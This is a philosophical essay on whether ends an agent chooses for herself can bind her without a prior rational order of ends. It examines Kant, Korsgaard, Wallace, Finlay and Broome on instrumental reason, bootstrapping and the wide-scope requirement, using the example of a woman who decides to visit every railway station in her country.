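# Can Self-Chosen Ends Bind an Agent Without a Prior Rational Order of Ends?

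## What it would mean for a chosen end to bind

In the philosophy of action, an end is what an agent acts for. Immanuel Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, defines it as an object of choice whose idea determines someone to act so as to produce it. Some ends come with a person's duties or circumstances. Others she could decline without fault, such as improving her Italian, learning to bake bread or walking a pilgrim route. The Kantian philosopher Andrews Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, calls such ends discretionary, meaning that they are optional from the point of view of reason. Philosophers disagree about whether adopting one puts her under a new claim or changes only her plans. If there is a new claim, it may come from the choice alone, or it may also depend on something that already made some ends worth having.

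If someone saves money to buy a house and wants to live in it for its own sake, the savings are an instrumental end and living there is a final end. Some ways of caring about a thing fit neither label. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes a scarf that its owner treasures as the token of a friendship, although other scarves keep her warmer. She does not use the scarf to get friendship, yet its value to her derives from the friendship. Final ends are the hard case for any theory of binding because, unlike instrumental ends, they cannot get their support from a further end.

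Wanting an end is also different from willing it. A man can want for thirty years to speak Italian and never open a grammar book. Kant, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguishes willing from a mere wish and describes it as "the summoning up of all the means" within one's control. R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, builds a theory of action on this difference. He rejects the model on which beliefs and desires together account for all motivation, and adds a separate capacity for choice. The choice need not be dramatic. Reath points out that people often fall into their ends, find after a while that an activity matters to them, and only then affirm it, which he also counts as setting an end.

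### What moves an agent and what binds it

A person's settled plans affect what she does, so anyone who knows them can predict her better. That influence does not settle whether the plans bind her, and in *Normativity* the British philosopher Derek Parfit accuses many of his colleagues of confusing what moves a person with what binds her. He separates two questions. "What shall I do?" asks for a decision, which no adviser can supply, while "What should I do?" has an answer that other people might know. Someone trapped in a burning building may conclude that she should jump, since nothing else will save her life, but she must still decide to jump, and if she is irrational, she may stay where she is. Parfit also borrows an example of a man who needs medicine but does not care about his own future, and whom no deliberation would bring to care. Parfit argues that it still makes sense to claim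 that the man has a reason to take the medicine.

Parfit goes further and holds that truths about reasons cannot be reduced to facts about anyone's desires, which many philosophers deny. The distinction does not depend on that view. Even a theorist who derives every reason from desire allows that people act against their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a smoker whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to light up. So a chosen end binds an agent, in the sense that matters here, if she makes a mistake when she ignores it. An end that once moved her strongly does not bind her if ignoring it is only a change in her behavior.

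The mistake could concern a reason or a rational requirement. A reason counts in favour of an action, and the agent can weigh it against other reasons. A rational requirement is a demand that her attitudes fit together, and she violates one if she intends an end, believes a certain step is necessary for it, and refuses to take that step.

An agent's attitudes can be coherent even when the agent has no reason to act on them. The encyclopedia describes a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and therefore intends to press the button. His attitudes fit together perfectly, but on any theory that ties reasons to what is of value, he has no reason to press it.

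### The woman and the railway stations

A woman decides to visit every railway station in her country. Before she decided, she had no reason for or against doing it. Nobody had dared her, she was not writing a book, and the trips would not keep her from anyone who needed her.

The stipulation must also cover her desires. On a desire-based theory, in the encyclopedia's sense, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest intrinsic desires, so a lifelong passion for branch lines would already have given her a reason to go. We therefore assume that she is no more drawn to stations than to lighthouses or to staying at home. This makes the case purer than most in the literature. Reath's examples include a trip down the Amazon, and he assumes that the people who adopt such ends find them worthwhile and can say why. In the encyclopedia's example, a shopper who ought to take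 a can of beans faces two equally good ones. The shopper has a reason to take one of them, but the woman lacks even that kind of reason. Perhaps no actual person ever chose anything with no reason at all to choose it. The example is still useful because it excludes other explanations, such as a promise to her father to make the tour, so if something now binds her, it can only be the decision.

Now suppose that trains stop at some of the stations only twice a week, that she cannot finish without a timetable, and that a timetable costs money. She knows all this. Last week, buying one would have been pointless. She will probably buy one now, but that prediction does not show that her plan binds her. A stronger claim is that she now has a reason to buy one, which she could weigh against the price. A different claim is that she would be irrational to keep the plan and refuse to buy the timetable.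 Kant supports something like this last claim when he writes that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means in his control, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, remarks that most philosophers find the requirement to take the means uncontroversial and have not said what grounds it.

The natural way to state the requirement, that if you have an end you ought to take the means, is too simple. Jonathan Way objects in *Instrumental Rationality* that taking the means to some ends would be wicked or crazy, and then you ought not to take them. In Kant's example, a physician's precepts for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth insofar as each serves its purpose perfectly. Buying the timetable isn't wicked, but if the tour has no merit, it may be a small waste of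 money, and her decision to take the tour does not obviously make it less of one.

Suppose next that she has seen half the stations and stops. She might still regard the tour as her project but every Saturday prefer to stay on the sofa, or she might consider the matter and drop the project. Reath holds that her commitment stays in force until she rescinds it. On his view, fading enjoyment can be a good reason to abandon the end, but it does not excuse her for doing nothing while she still has that end. Kant is at least as permissive about rescinding. He writes that with a discretionary aim, "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim".

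If a person can cancel a rule whenever she likes, simply because she wants to, the rule seems to constrain her only weakly. A defender of self-chosen ends has to say either that the rule really does bind her until she cancels it or that cancelling it is harder than it seems. The example of the half-finished tour may also mislead, because by now the woman may have come to love the tour, or have a half-filled notebook that she would be sorry to waste. Those would be new considerations, and if they give her reason not to stop, that reason does not depend on her original decision.

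### Three things a prior order of ends might be

A prior rational order of ends is anything that determines, before the agent chooses, which ends are worth having or which she must have. Three quite different things fit this definition.

A prior rational order of ends could be a set of facts about value. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) uses the name "realism" for the view that some facts about reasons hold before anyone deliberates, and that deliberation can get them right or wrong. It contrasts realism with Kantian constructivism, on which the norms of practical reason bind agents because of how those norms relate to the agents' own wills. A realist can accept that some choices have no single right answer. The facts might count against cruelty and in favour of friendship, but leave it optional whether to take an interest in railway stations.

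A prior order might instead consist of ends that reason requires of every agent. Kant names two, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Other people can force me into actions that serve their ends, he argues, but they cannot force me to have an end, because only I can make something my end. I can, however, constrain myself to adopt an end, and he thinks practical reason demands that I do so for these two. Kant starts from duty and asks which ends we have a duty to adopt, rather than inferring a duty to promote perfection and happiness from their value.

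Lastly, there may be an end that all agents of a certain kind have by nature. Kant thinks happiness is such an end, one we can presuppose "safely and a priori" in every human being. On its face, this is a claim about what human beings are like. We would need a further argument to conclude that happiness is worth pursuing, or that someone who neglects her own happiness makes a mistake.

An account can reject one of these kinds of order and rely on another, and Kant's seems to. Reath, following Thomas Hill, reads him as denying that there are values independent of human interests for reason to discover, and reports a consensus that Kant recognised no final end that reason requires apart from moral ones. Kant still has two ends required by morality and one given by nature. A follower of David Hume, who gives reason no authority over final ends, will reject both independent values and required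 ends, but can agree that human beings share some aims as a matter of psychology. A realist about value can do without a natural end. Even a decisive argument against values that precede choice therefore does not show that choice binds by itself, because another kind of order may remain and may be what makes the chosen end binding.

### Chosen because good, or good because chosen

An old question is whether we choose things because they are good or they are good because we choose them. Aristotle took the first side in the *Metaphysics*, writing that desire follows on opinion rather than opinion on desire, "for the thinking is the starting-point". Some seventeenth-century philosophers held the reverse, that we judge a thing good because we already strive for it. Both claims are about desire, which can simply come over a person, whereas the modern Kantian version is about choice, which is something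 a person does. Reath quotes Korsgaard's thesis that rational choice "makes its object good", a thesis that Donald Regan attacks. Hill asks similarly whether severe physical pains are reasons for choice or reasons by choice. Pain is the least promising case for anyone who wants to trace reasons back to us, but he answers that severe pains are reasons by choice. On his view, to say that severe pain has objective force is to say that people who deliberate properly do always count it as a reason.

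Both views have trouble explaining the woman's choice of the stations. If people choose well by recognising what is good, she had nothing to recognise, and her decision looks like an idle preference that cannot oblige her to anything. If choosing something makes it good, lighthouses would have been just as good had she picked them, the poisoner's end would be as good as the physician's, and it is hard to see how she could ever have chosen badly.

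Reath takes a position between the two, on which an end might bind without being good. He denies that choosing an end makes it good, and holds that a person chooses rationally only if something about the end already merits the choice. But once a person has judged an end worthwhile and committed herself to it, she has an additional reason, or is under an additional requirement, to pursue it. The woman with the stations does not meet Reath's condition, because by stipulation her end had nothing to recommend it. His account therefore gives her no clear ground for buying the timetable.

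There are three possible answers to the main question, and the boldest is that choosing an end creates reasons to pursue it. The woman then has a reason to weigh against the price of the timetable and, for as long as the tour remains her end, against the appeal of the sofa. The standard objection is that, if this were so, people could give themselves reasons to do anything at all by adopting ends they had no reason to adopt. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that this manoeuvre, known as bootstrapping, is widely regarded as implausible.

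A more modest answer, which owes much to John Broome, is that choice creates only demands of coherence. She must not keep the plan while refusing to buy the timetable, but she can satisfy that demand equally well by buying it or by giving up the tour. Even halfway through, she may drop the tour without error, as long as she doesn't go on intending it while refusing to do what she knows it now requires. This answer treats the harmless traveller and the poisoner alike, which seems right for a test of consistency. But it leaves unclear why anyone should care about consistency as such, if people can achieve it equally well by doing something sensible or something dreadful.

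Another answer is that choice binds only given a prior order of ends. Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a family of arguments for the claim that reasons to pursue the means presuppose ends "worth pursuing", or at least adequate reasons for pursuing them. If so, the woman's decision gives her no reason to buy anything. This view is compatible with the coherence answer, since her decision could expose her to a charge of inconsistency even if any reason to buy the timetable must come from elsewhere. Where that reason comes from depends on which prior order there is. Facts about value might favour the tour, contrary to the stipulation. If the only order is a natural aim at happiness, the tour has a claim on her so far as she has made it part of her happiness, and a few unpleasant trips could end that claim.

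## From willing an end to taking the means

Kant considered this step easy. In the *Groundwork* he asks how imperatives are possible, meaning what gives them their force as commands, and answers that imperatives of skill, which prescribe means to particular ends, need no special discussion. He says it is analytic that whoever wills the end wills the means, since the idea of willing an end already includes willing the means. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains the connection through the idea of a cause. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and an agent's means are the causes available to her. Once the woman with the railway stations sets herself to make the tour, she has set herself to do what the tour takes, even if she does not yet know what that is.

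The word "analytic" can mislead here. If willing an end guaranteed willing the means, as being a triangle guarantees having three sides, nobody could will the end without willing the means, and there would be no point in commanding anyone to do so. This is why Kant adds the proviso that reason must have decisive influence. Korsgaard prefers to call the principle constitutive of volition. She means that it is a standard that belongs to willing as such, and that an attempt to will something may fall short of it, much as an attempt at an English sentence may break the rules of English.

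### Two explanations that Korsgaard rejects

Korsgaard's 1997 paper examines two older explanations of why we must take the means to our ends. Empiricists in Hume's tradition say desire supplies our ends and reason only finds the means. Korsgaard objects that they cannot explain how the principle of taking the means to our ends guides anyone. Suppose a person's end is whatever she wants most, and what she does shows what she wants most. The woman with the railway tour leaves the timetable on the counter and spends the money on lunch. On this view she wanted lunch more than the tour, so lunch was her end, and she took an effective means to it. Whatever she had done, we could have found an end that it served. She can be wrong about when the trains run, but she cannot knowingly fail to take the means to her end, and a principle that nobody can violate cannot guide anyone.

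Korsgaard considers two ways an empiricist could restate the instrumental principle. The first is that if you are going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. This draws a conclusion about reasons from a fact about what someone will do. The second is that if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. This avoids that inference but presupposes reasons for ends, which the instrumental principle cannot supply. So anyone who thinks the instrumental principle is the only principle of practical reason cannot add that desiring a thing is a reason to pursue it, because that would be another principle.

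Realists, whom Korsgaard also calls dogmatic rationalists, treat the principle as a truth that rational people recognise and apply. They can easily explain violations, since a person can know a truth and ignore it. They have more difficulty explaining how the truth moves anyone to act. The woman may sincerely accept that people ought to take the means to their ends and still wonder what this has to do with her purse. If she needs a further truth, that one ought to act on such truths, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. Korsgaard argues that the instrumental principle cannot be one more truth for us to apply in acting, because we use it whenever we apply a truth in acting. Acting on any "ought" already involves taking steps to comply with it.

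Korsgaard finds the same fault in an argument that Kant's text suggests. The argument is that whoever wills the end wills the means so far as he is rational; I will the end; so I ought to will the means. The first premise already includes the claim that rationality requires taking the means, so the argument cannot explain that requirement to someone who asks about it.

A realist can reply to the regress that responding to a truth requires a capacity as well as the truth itself, and that no list of truths could replace that capacity. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because the capacity is the will, and the realist now has to explain what makes the will work well or badly.

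### A standard that belongs to willing

Korsgaard herself answers that the principle describes what willing is. When the woman commits herself to the tour, she gives herself an instruction that also covers the means. She both gives the instruction and has to carry it out, and she may fail. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a woman is resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters, but when her turn comes she walks away in terror. Korsgaard thinks she violated the principle, whereas an empiricist who infers people's ends from their conduct would have to say that her end was to get away.

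The 2024 paper makes this more precise by distinguishing three things called a "hypothetical imperative". Kant uses the term for a clause such as "you ought to exercise", which applies only to people who will to be healthy or have some other end that exercise serves. The second is the whole conditional, "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise", which applies to every rational being with a body like ours, including people who do not care about their health. The third is the general principle behind that conditional, that we must take the means to our ends. Korsgaard argues that this principle is not hypothetical, because it obligates all rational beings without condition. Thomas Hill had argued that it is hypothetical, because it prescribes nothing specific until we know a person's ends. The two may partly be using the word differently. On either usage, the woman's choice determines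 which means the principle requires her to take, but she did not choose to be subject to the principle.

Korsgaard uses this point to correct Kant. Kant thought the categorical imperative needed a special justification, a "deduction", because it has no desire behind it, whereas a hypothetical imperative gets its motivating force from the desire for the end. She replies that desire does not supply that force even in the hypothetical case. Wanting to be healthy may cause someone to want to exercise, but his reason to exercise comes from willing to be healthy. If he had a duty to stay healthy, he would have a reason to exercise whether or not he wanted health. He has no reason to take the means to something he desires but cannot will.

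An obvious objection is that the force of the imperative seems to depend on the desire. If a man finds exercise so disgusting that he stops wanting to be healthy, or decides that health is not worth the trouble, he no longer has to exercise. Korsgaard answers that a person wills an action that includes both the means and the end, in this case exercising in order to be healthy. The desire may prompt him to consider that action, and losing the desire may prompt him to reconsider, but he has a reason to exercise only once he adopts the action.

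Korsgaard then derives both kinds of imperative from the idea that an action is the agent's own rational causality. Someone who acts is trying to be a cause, and causes have to be effective, so he must take the means. The effects also have to be his own, which requires him to act on a principle that he regards as a law for his conduct. This does not yet yield morality because, as she admits, Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws are ones that we would take to be laws for anyone in our circumstances. A reader who doubts that step can accept her account of means and ends without accepting the rest.

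### Why it cannot stand alone

So far, Korsgaard's account seems to favor the woman with the tour. She has made up her mind, and a standard internal to her own will now requires a timetable. But Korsgaard argues later in the 1997 paper that the instrumental principle cannot be the only principle of practical reason. She holds that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends.

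The argument depends on what it takes to stay committed. On a wet Saturday, the woman needs a reason to go out. Recalling that she wanted to go last month will not help, because now she wants to stay in. To will the tour, rather than merely be drawn to it now and then, she must treat having willed it as a reason to continue. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that "your willing the end in a sense makes it good".

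Korsgaard tests this on a character she calls the heroic existentialist, who sees nothing independently good in an end but commits himself to it anyway. The woman with the railway tour is close to this figure. Korsgaard seems unsure whether anyone could have this attitude. Even if someone did, he would be relying on more than the instrumental principle, because he would be assuming that having willed an end gives him a reason to pursue it. That principle covers only what to do about an end once he has it.

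Korsgaard is well known for defending self-legislation, the view that we are bound by laws we give ourselves, but her argument here also makes her a critic of purely self-chosen ends. If a person had only the ends she happened to pick, and no principle gave any of them a claim on her, picking them would not oblige her to do anything. The 2024 paper holds just as firmly that willing an end gives someone a reason to take the means only if she has a reason to will the end, and only if both end and means are morally permissible. The tour is permissible, but by stipulation the woman had no reason to will it.

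How much this argument establishes depends on which of Korsgaard's conclusions we take. In the strongest version, there must be ends that reason requires us to have. In the weakest, there must be something that gives our ends "normative status". A principle that left us free to adopt any harmless end, and gave that end a claim on us once we had adopted it, would satisfy the weak version without requiring anyone to adopt any end. The wet Saturday example supports the weak version at most, because it shows only that the woman needs to see some point in going on, not that the point must come from an end everyone is required to have. It is also hard to see how a required end, such as promoting other people's happiness, could give her a reason to buy a timetable.

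### Pursuing ends one does not endorse

Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than desiring, but denies that choosing an end includes endorsing it. His evidence is weakness of will (akrasia), in which people act against their own judgment about what is best to do. In one of his examples, someone in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all his roommate's books and carries them out to the yard. He does not think this is the best thing to do, and he may not think there is anything good about it.

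Korsgaard argues that this description must leave something out. On her view, an action differs from a mere event in someone's body only if the agent could fail to carry out what she has chosen, and that is possible only if her choice commits her to a general principle about her reasons. Wallace agrees that a choice must be something one can fail to carry out, but he thinks an ordinary plan meets that condition. The book burner fails if he overlooks the cookbooks in the kitchen, whether or not he thinks anything justifies burning them.

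He doesn't need a justification to keep going, either. He can tell himself that this is what he resolved to do, which is no justification unless he is a heroic existentialist, but people often carry on without one. Wallace's example is a viewer who keeps flipping through television channels long after it has become clear that nothing is on and that he should go back to work. People even turn the television on knowing this in advance. Wallace contrasts choice with belief. It is paradoxical to say that something is true but that one does not believe it, but not to say that one ought to do one thing but is going to do another.

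Wallace then asks what the instrumental principle requires of such people. Someone decides, against his better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and tracks down the one shop in town that will sell it to him. Wallace calls this kind of skill cleverness. It looks like a form of rationality, even though the agent rejects the end it serves. If he were still determined to have the rum but would not walk into the shop, he would be irrational in just the way the principle describes. So the principle applies even to ends that no one, including the agent, endorses. Wallace does not conclude that the agent has a reason to enter the shop, since the agent can satisfy the principle equally well by giving up the rum.

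We still need to explain why it is irrational to keep an end but refuse the means if the end has nothing to recommend it. According to Wallace, Broome answers that to intend something is to be set to make a proposition true, so ordinary logic takes us from the end to whatever must be true for us to achieve it. Wallace worries that this proves too much. If Wallace must drive to work by a certain time and the street is covered with acorns, he will necessarily crush some, but he is not irrational if he doesn't intend to. Broome can distinguish necessary means from necessary side effects, but Wallace thinks he must then explain the difference.

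Wallace's alternative relies on what a person believes when she intends something. The woman with the tour intends to see every station, so she believes that she can. She also believes that she can do so only if she intends to buy a timetable, and she knows that she has no such intention. These three beliefs cannot all be true. To make them consistent, she must either form the intention to buy the timetable or drop the tour. The argument has no premise about whether she thinks the tour is worthwhile.

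The agent might wrongly believe that she intends to buy the timetable, in which case her beliefs would be consistent but she would still be violating the principle. Wallace replies that an intention has to shape a person's conscious planning to count as one, so people can usually tell what they intend. Someone who gets this wrong is open to rational criticism, and the only rational way for the agent to believe that she intends to buy the timetable is to actually intend it.

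His account covers only necessary means, and few means are strictly necessary. A lecturer running late for class, for example, might still be picked up by a passing helicopter. Wallace extends the account to means that are necessary given what the agent takes for granted, such as that she won't steal a neighbour's car. But he concedes that we also criticise people for neglecting means that are sensible but not necessary, such as starting a conference paper in good time, and that this criticism probably presupposes that they endorse their ends.

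The best Kantian reply begins by conceding the example of the man and his rum. Wallace has shown that a demand for consistency applies to people who do not endorse their ends, so Korsgaard's claim that such people would be under no *requirement* to take the means is too strong. But he agrees that this demand gives nobody a reason to take the means. Korsgaard can therefore fall back on the claim, as she puts it in 2024, that a *reason* to take them depends on something that supports the end. A Kantian may also doubt that Wallace has located the fault correctly. The woman's beliefs conflict because she is determined to make the tour and is doing nothing about it, so her mistake seems to lie in her will rather than in her beliefs.

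Wallace concedes that an intention that conflicts with a person's judgment is a poor basis for planning. Someone who thinks he ought to spend next Saturday on admissions files, but intends to watch a game instead, will half hope that he does not carry out his intention. This matters for long projects, and the woman's tour will take years. Her case is different, though, because she does not think she ought to be doing something else. She simply has no judgment in favour of the tour, and we cannot tell from Wallace's cases whether someone would keep to a plan like that through repeated discouragement.

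### Whether anyone can break the rule

Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, draws the opposite lesson from the same difficulty about keeping an end while refusing the means. He argues that there is no instrumental norm of reason. A command of reason would have to pass two tests. First, people must be able to violate it, since otherwise it could not direct them. Second, the expectation that they comply must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. Finlay tries several wordings and finds that any that passes one test fails the other.

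The norm must concern what we intend, not whatever we desire. We could violate a norm that required us to take the means to whatever we desire, but that requirement would be unreasonable. Someone may prize world peace and believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population could bring it about. He is not rationally required to start killing, or to stop prizing peace. The norm must also concern means that we believe to be necessary, since it is not irrational to neglect a means one has never heard of. And it must allow us to give up the end instead. A man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, and finds that he could get one only by stealing it, may sensibly drop the plan. Finlay's resulting rule is that if you intend an end and believe that a certain action is the necessary means, you ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

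He thinks that this demand is reasonable and that nobody can fail to meet it. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and to intend the necessary means is to intend the same thing. This does not yet show that one must intend the particular action that is the means. Suppose a man turns on the light to see the kitten and avoid stepping on it. He knows that this will also startle the fish, but he does not intend that. Finlay replies that an intention is a disposition to steer one's deliberation towards a target. As long as the man aims to see the kitten and believes that he has to turn on the light to do it, he will steer towards turning on the light. If he does not, he no longer aims to see the kitten. He does not steer towards startling the fish, because that does not help him see the kitten.

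Finlay applies this to the standard examples of irrationality. A smoker who is resolved to quit lights another cigarette, but one more cigarette is compatible with quitting tomorrow. If he had resolved never to smoke again from this minute on, lighting up would mean he had dropped that resolution. The woman who flees from the roller coaster is no longer resolved to ride it. Both may still wish they had gone through with it, but a wish is not an intention. Raz suggests that feelings of conflict and guilt show that such people still have the end. Finlay answers that we can feel guilty about ends we merely desired, or thought we should have had.

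Korsgaard replies that willing extends over time. To will an end is to commit oneself to it on later occasions too, even when one is tempted to do something else. Someone who always gave way to boredom or fear would never really will anything, and her will would be no different from her strongest impulse. Finlay responds that this argument applies only to people who nearly always give way, so it allows many lapses, just as one can skip brushing one's teeth now and then. He also argues that if complying with the principle is part of what acting is, nobody who acts can violate it, so it is not a norm. But if people can violate it, he adds, we still need to know why they should not.

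A constitutive standard offers a position between the two, since an attempt at willing can be recognisable as willing and still be defective. Finlay's account of intention makes this easier to believe than he allows. He describes an intention as a disposition, and people do not always act on their dispositions. He admits that someone may have an intention that slips her mind and then fail to act on it, but he treats such cases mainly as failures of memory, or else denies that she has the intention at that moment. Yet if distraction can stop a disposition from operating, it is not obvious why fear or tiredness could never do so when she knows quite well what she is doing.

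Finlay's diagnosis is persuasive for a single act here and now. If someone stands in front of the switch, knows what it is for and does not touch it, we have very little reason to say that he is aiming to see the kitten. The diagnosis can be less convincing for long projects. Suppose that the woman has turned down a job that would have left her no time for the tour, and still marks off stations on her map. One afternoon, knowing it is her last chance to buy a timetable, she goes home without it. The rest of her conduct is good evidence that she still has the end, and it seems natural to say that she has failed by her own standards. If she never thinks about stations again, Finlay's description fits better.

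Finlay holds that every "ought" is relative to some end. The woman ought to buy the timetable in order to complete the tour, even if she doesn't know that she needs one. But every other desire she has, including the desire to stay on the sofa, also supports an "ought". If there are only such relative "oughts", ignoring the tour is a mistake only relative to the end of completing it.

### Whether instrumental reason needs moral support

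Some readers of Kant object that Korsgaard has added a foundation where Kant saw no need for one. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* argues that there could be genuine instrumental norms even if there were no other norms of action, and reconstructs how an agent's own will produces them. Suppose a man is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that he can do so only by giving up chocolate. If he cannot bring himself to do that, he has to abandon the goal. If he keeps the goal, it becomes necessary for him to want to give up chocolate. But he does not automatically want this, and often feels a strong urge to eat some, so he faces the necessity as a demand: he ought to eat no chocolate now. The demand disappears when he complies or gives up the goal.

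On this account, we need not deduce the particular "ought" from a general principle about ends and means. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also rejects Korsgaard's claim that the reason to take the means must derive from a reason to pursue the end, if the latter has to be a reason by some standard of what one ought to do. The man may have decided to lose weight simply because he preferred to, and may even have known that the decision was against his interests. His preference is a subjective reason, and it is enough to start the sequence. Norms of prudence can still take precedence over his goal, and so can moral norms, if there are any.

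This explains well how a demand that a person created can come to feel external to him, but it less clearly explains why he should comply. The sequence depends on the claim that an agent cannot *consistently* will an end and refuse the means. A Kantian can ask what is wrong with being inconsistent. If nothing is, the "ought" only describes the tension between a man's resolution and his appetite. If something is, then a norm of consistency already applied to him before he thought about his weight, and this is very close to the general principle that Korsgaard says binds all rational beings. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* is right, against the Korsgaard of 1997, that such a norm has no moral content and recommends no ends.

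Kong defends the independence of instrumental reason for a different purpose, which is to protect the authority of morality. On Kong's reading, hypothetical imperatives are subject to standards of theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency, so we have to get the facts right and use means that work. The standard for morality is instead the self-legislation of pure practical reason. If Korsgaard were right that every choice of an end already involves willing one's maxim as a universal law, Kong argues, we would confuse the two kinds of norm and could no longer criticise instrumental choices from an independent moral standpoint. We would also lose Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which he calls analytic, and the categorical imperative, which he calls synthetic because no prior volition contains it.

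Korsgaard's 2024 paper answers the point about Kant's distinction by separating particular imperatives from the general principles behind them. Kant contrasts "you ought to exercise", which depends on a prior volition, with a particular moral command, which does not. But neither of the two general principles depends on a prior volition, and both come from the nature of willing. Korsgaard can therefore keep the contrast between particular imperatives. She can also allow morality to limit instrumental choice, since a person can be effective without acting on a law of their own.

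Kong borrows from the philosopher G. A. Cohen the example of a Mafioso who has made it his end to kill someone. If instrumental reason stands alone, the Mafioso seems committed to taking the means, and Kong suspects that Korsgaard moralises instrumental reason to avoid this conclusion. Like the madman with the nuclear button, though, the Mafioso gets no reason from consistency alone to load the gun. On Korsgaard's later account he has no reason to load it, because his end is impermissible. The railway tour is permissible, but the woman had no reason to will it in the first place, so if she now has a reason to buy the timetable, her decision must have created it.

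## Whether deciding creates a reason: the bootstrapping objection

Most philosophers of action deny that a decision can itself create a reason. To them this would be bootstrapping, like lifting oneself off the floor by one's own bootstraps. Michael Bratman gave the objection its standard form in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He considers a person who judges one end to be better but, out of weakness, decides on another. If the decision were itself a reason to take the means to the worse end, it might tip the balance in favour of those means, even though the person thinks his own decision a bad one. Piller (2013) points out in *The Bootstrapping Objection* that in 1981 Bratman still accepted that even an irrational intention can make it rational to do what one intends.

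John Broome took up the objection and gave it a more general form. Broome (1999), in *Normative Requirements*, separated reasons from what he called normative requirements, and argued that philosophers had made mistakes by confusing them. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, applied the distinction to intentions. One of his arguments involves no weakness of will and no error. It starts from an act that someone has no reason either to do or to avoid, which is exactly the position of the woman with the railway stations. Applied to her, the argument has seven steps:

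1. She has no reason for or against making the tour.
2. She decides to make it, so she now intends to.
3. Suppose that intending to do something is a reason to do it.
4. Then she has a reason to make the tour.
5. She still has no reason not to make it.
6. So the balance of her reasons favours the tour, and she ought to make it.
7. Before she decided, it was not true that she ought to, and nothing else has changed. So she ought to make the tour because she decided to.

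Broome finds the conclusion implausible and rejects step 3. Stopping the argument at step 6 instead would leave step 4 in place, and at step 4 she already has a reason that she produced by deciding. The ground for stopping at step 6 would be that a slight reason can make an act attractive without making it something one ought to do.

### Adding up the reasons

Suppose a man can spend a free week in Paris or at home. His reasons for going to Paris have a combined weight of 5 and his reasons for staying home a weight of 6, so he ought to stay home. He adds them up wrongly and decides on Paris. If intending an option adds 2 to its weight, Paris now has 7 and home still has 6, so he ought to go to Paris. An hour later, before he has bought a ticket or told anyone, he discovers his mistake. Broome, whose example this is apart from the numbers, thinks that the man plainly should change his mind.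 But as long as he intends to go, his reasons for going outweigh his reasons for staying. If he changes his mind anyway, the 2 moves to the other side, so home has 8 and Paris has 5.

On this arithmetic, he cannot choose wrongly between options whose weights differ by less than 2, because whichever he chooses becomes the one he ought to take. A smaller bonus would not remove the problem. If an intention added only a tenth, choosing the weaker option would still make it the one he ought to take whenever the weights differed by less than a tenth.

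The woman with the stations begins with no reason for or against the tour. Her decision gives her a reason of weight 2 to go, so she ought to go. Suppose the price of the timetable is a reason of weight 1 against buying it. Before she decided, she had no reason to buy it, so she ought to have kept her money. If a reason for an end carries over to the necessary means, she now has a reason of weight 2 to buy the timetable, which outweighs the price. She has then made it the case that she ought to buy the timetable just by deciding to do something pointless.

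Shackel (2014), in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, imagines someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt and who therefore, it seems, ought to use cyanide. Suppose the aunt's life counts 1,000 against the murder, the inheritance counts 5 in favour, and deciding to kill her adds 2. The poisoner still ought not to kill her, but it is objectionable that someone who has decided on murder would have more reason to commit it than someone who is still hesitating. When the wrong is petty, deciding can even change what the agent ought to do. Suppose a man thinks of a joke at a colleague's expense, and the laugh counts 5 while the colleague's feelings count 6. He ought to keep quiet, but if resolving to tell the joke adds 2, he then ought to tell it.

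### Where the "ought" belongs

The objection leaves a puzzle, which Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, takes from Bratman. People manage their lives by forming intentions and then further intentions to carry them out. Once they intend an end, it is irrational for them to refuse the necessary means, and it is hard to see how an intention could make this difference if it gives no reason. Broome's solution depends on the scope of "ought", or how much of a sentence it governs.

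Let E stand for "she intends the end" and M for "she intends the means", and assume throughout that she believes the means to be necessary. O(...) stands for "she ought to see to it that ...". We can then write the rule that connects ends and means in two ways:

- Narrow scope: E → O(M). If she intends the end, she ought to intend the means.
- Wide scope: O(E → M). She ought to see to it that, if she intends the end, she intends the means.

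The narrow version permits what logicians call detachment. Given that she intends the end, O(M) follows, and we can assert it without mentioning the end again. On this version, she ought to intend to buy the timetable, and the poisoner ought to intend to buy the cyanide. Way calls this the detaching problem in *The Normativity of Rationality*, a survey of the debate. The wide version, combined with the same fact about her intention, implies nothing about M alone. Similarly, a bachelor must be unmarried and Tom is a bachelor, but it doesn't follow that Tom could not have married. The "must" applies to the connection between being a bachelor and being unmarried.

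In Way, *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, the wide requirement appears as an alternative: intend the means, or else do not intend the end. The poisoner can therefore satisfy it by letting his aunt live. Only one combination of attitudes breaks the rule:

| Intends the tour | Intends to buy the timetable | Narrow scope: E → O(M) | Wide scope: O(E → M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She does what she ought | She complies |
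| Yes | No | She breaks the rule | She breaks the rule |
| No | Yes | The rule does not apply | She complies |
| No | No | The rule does not apply | She complies |

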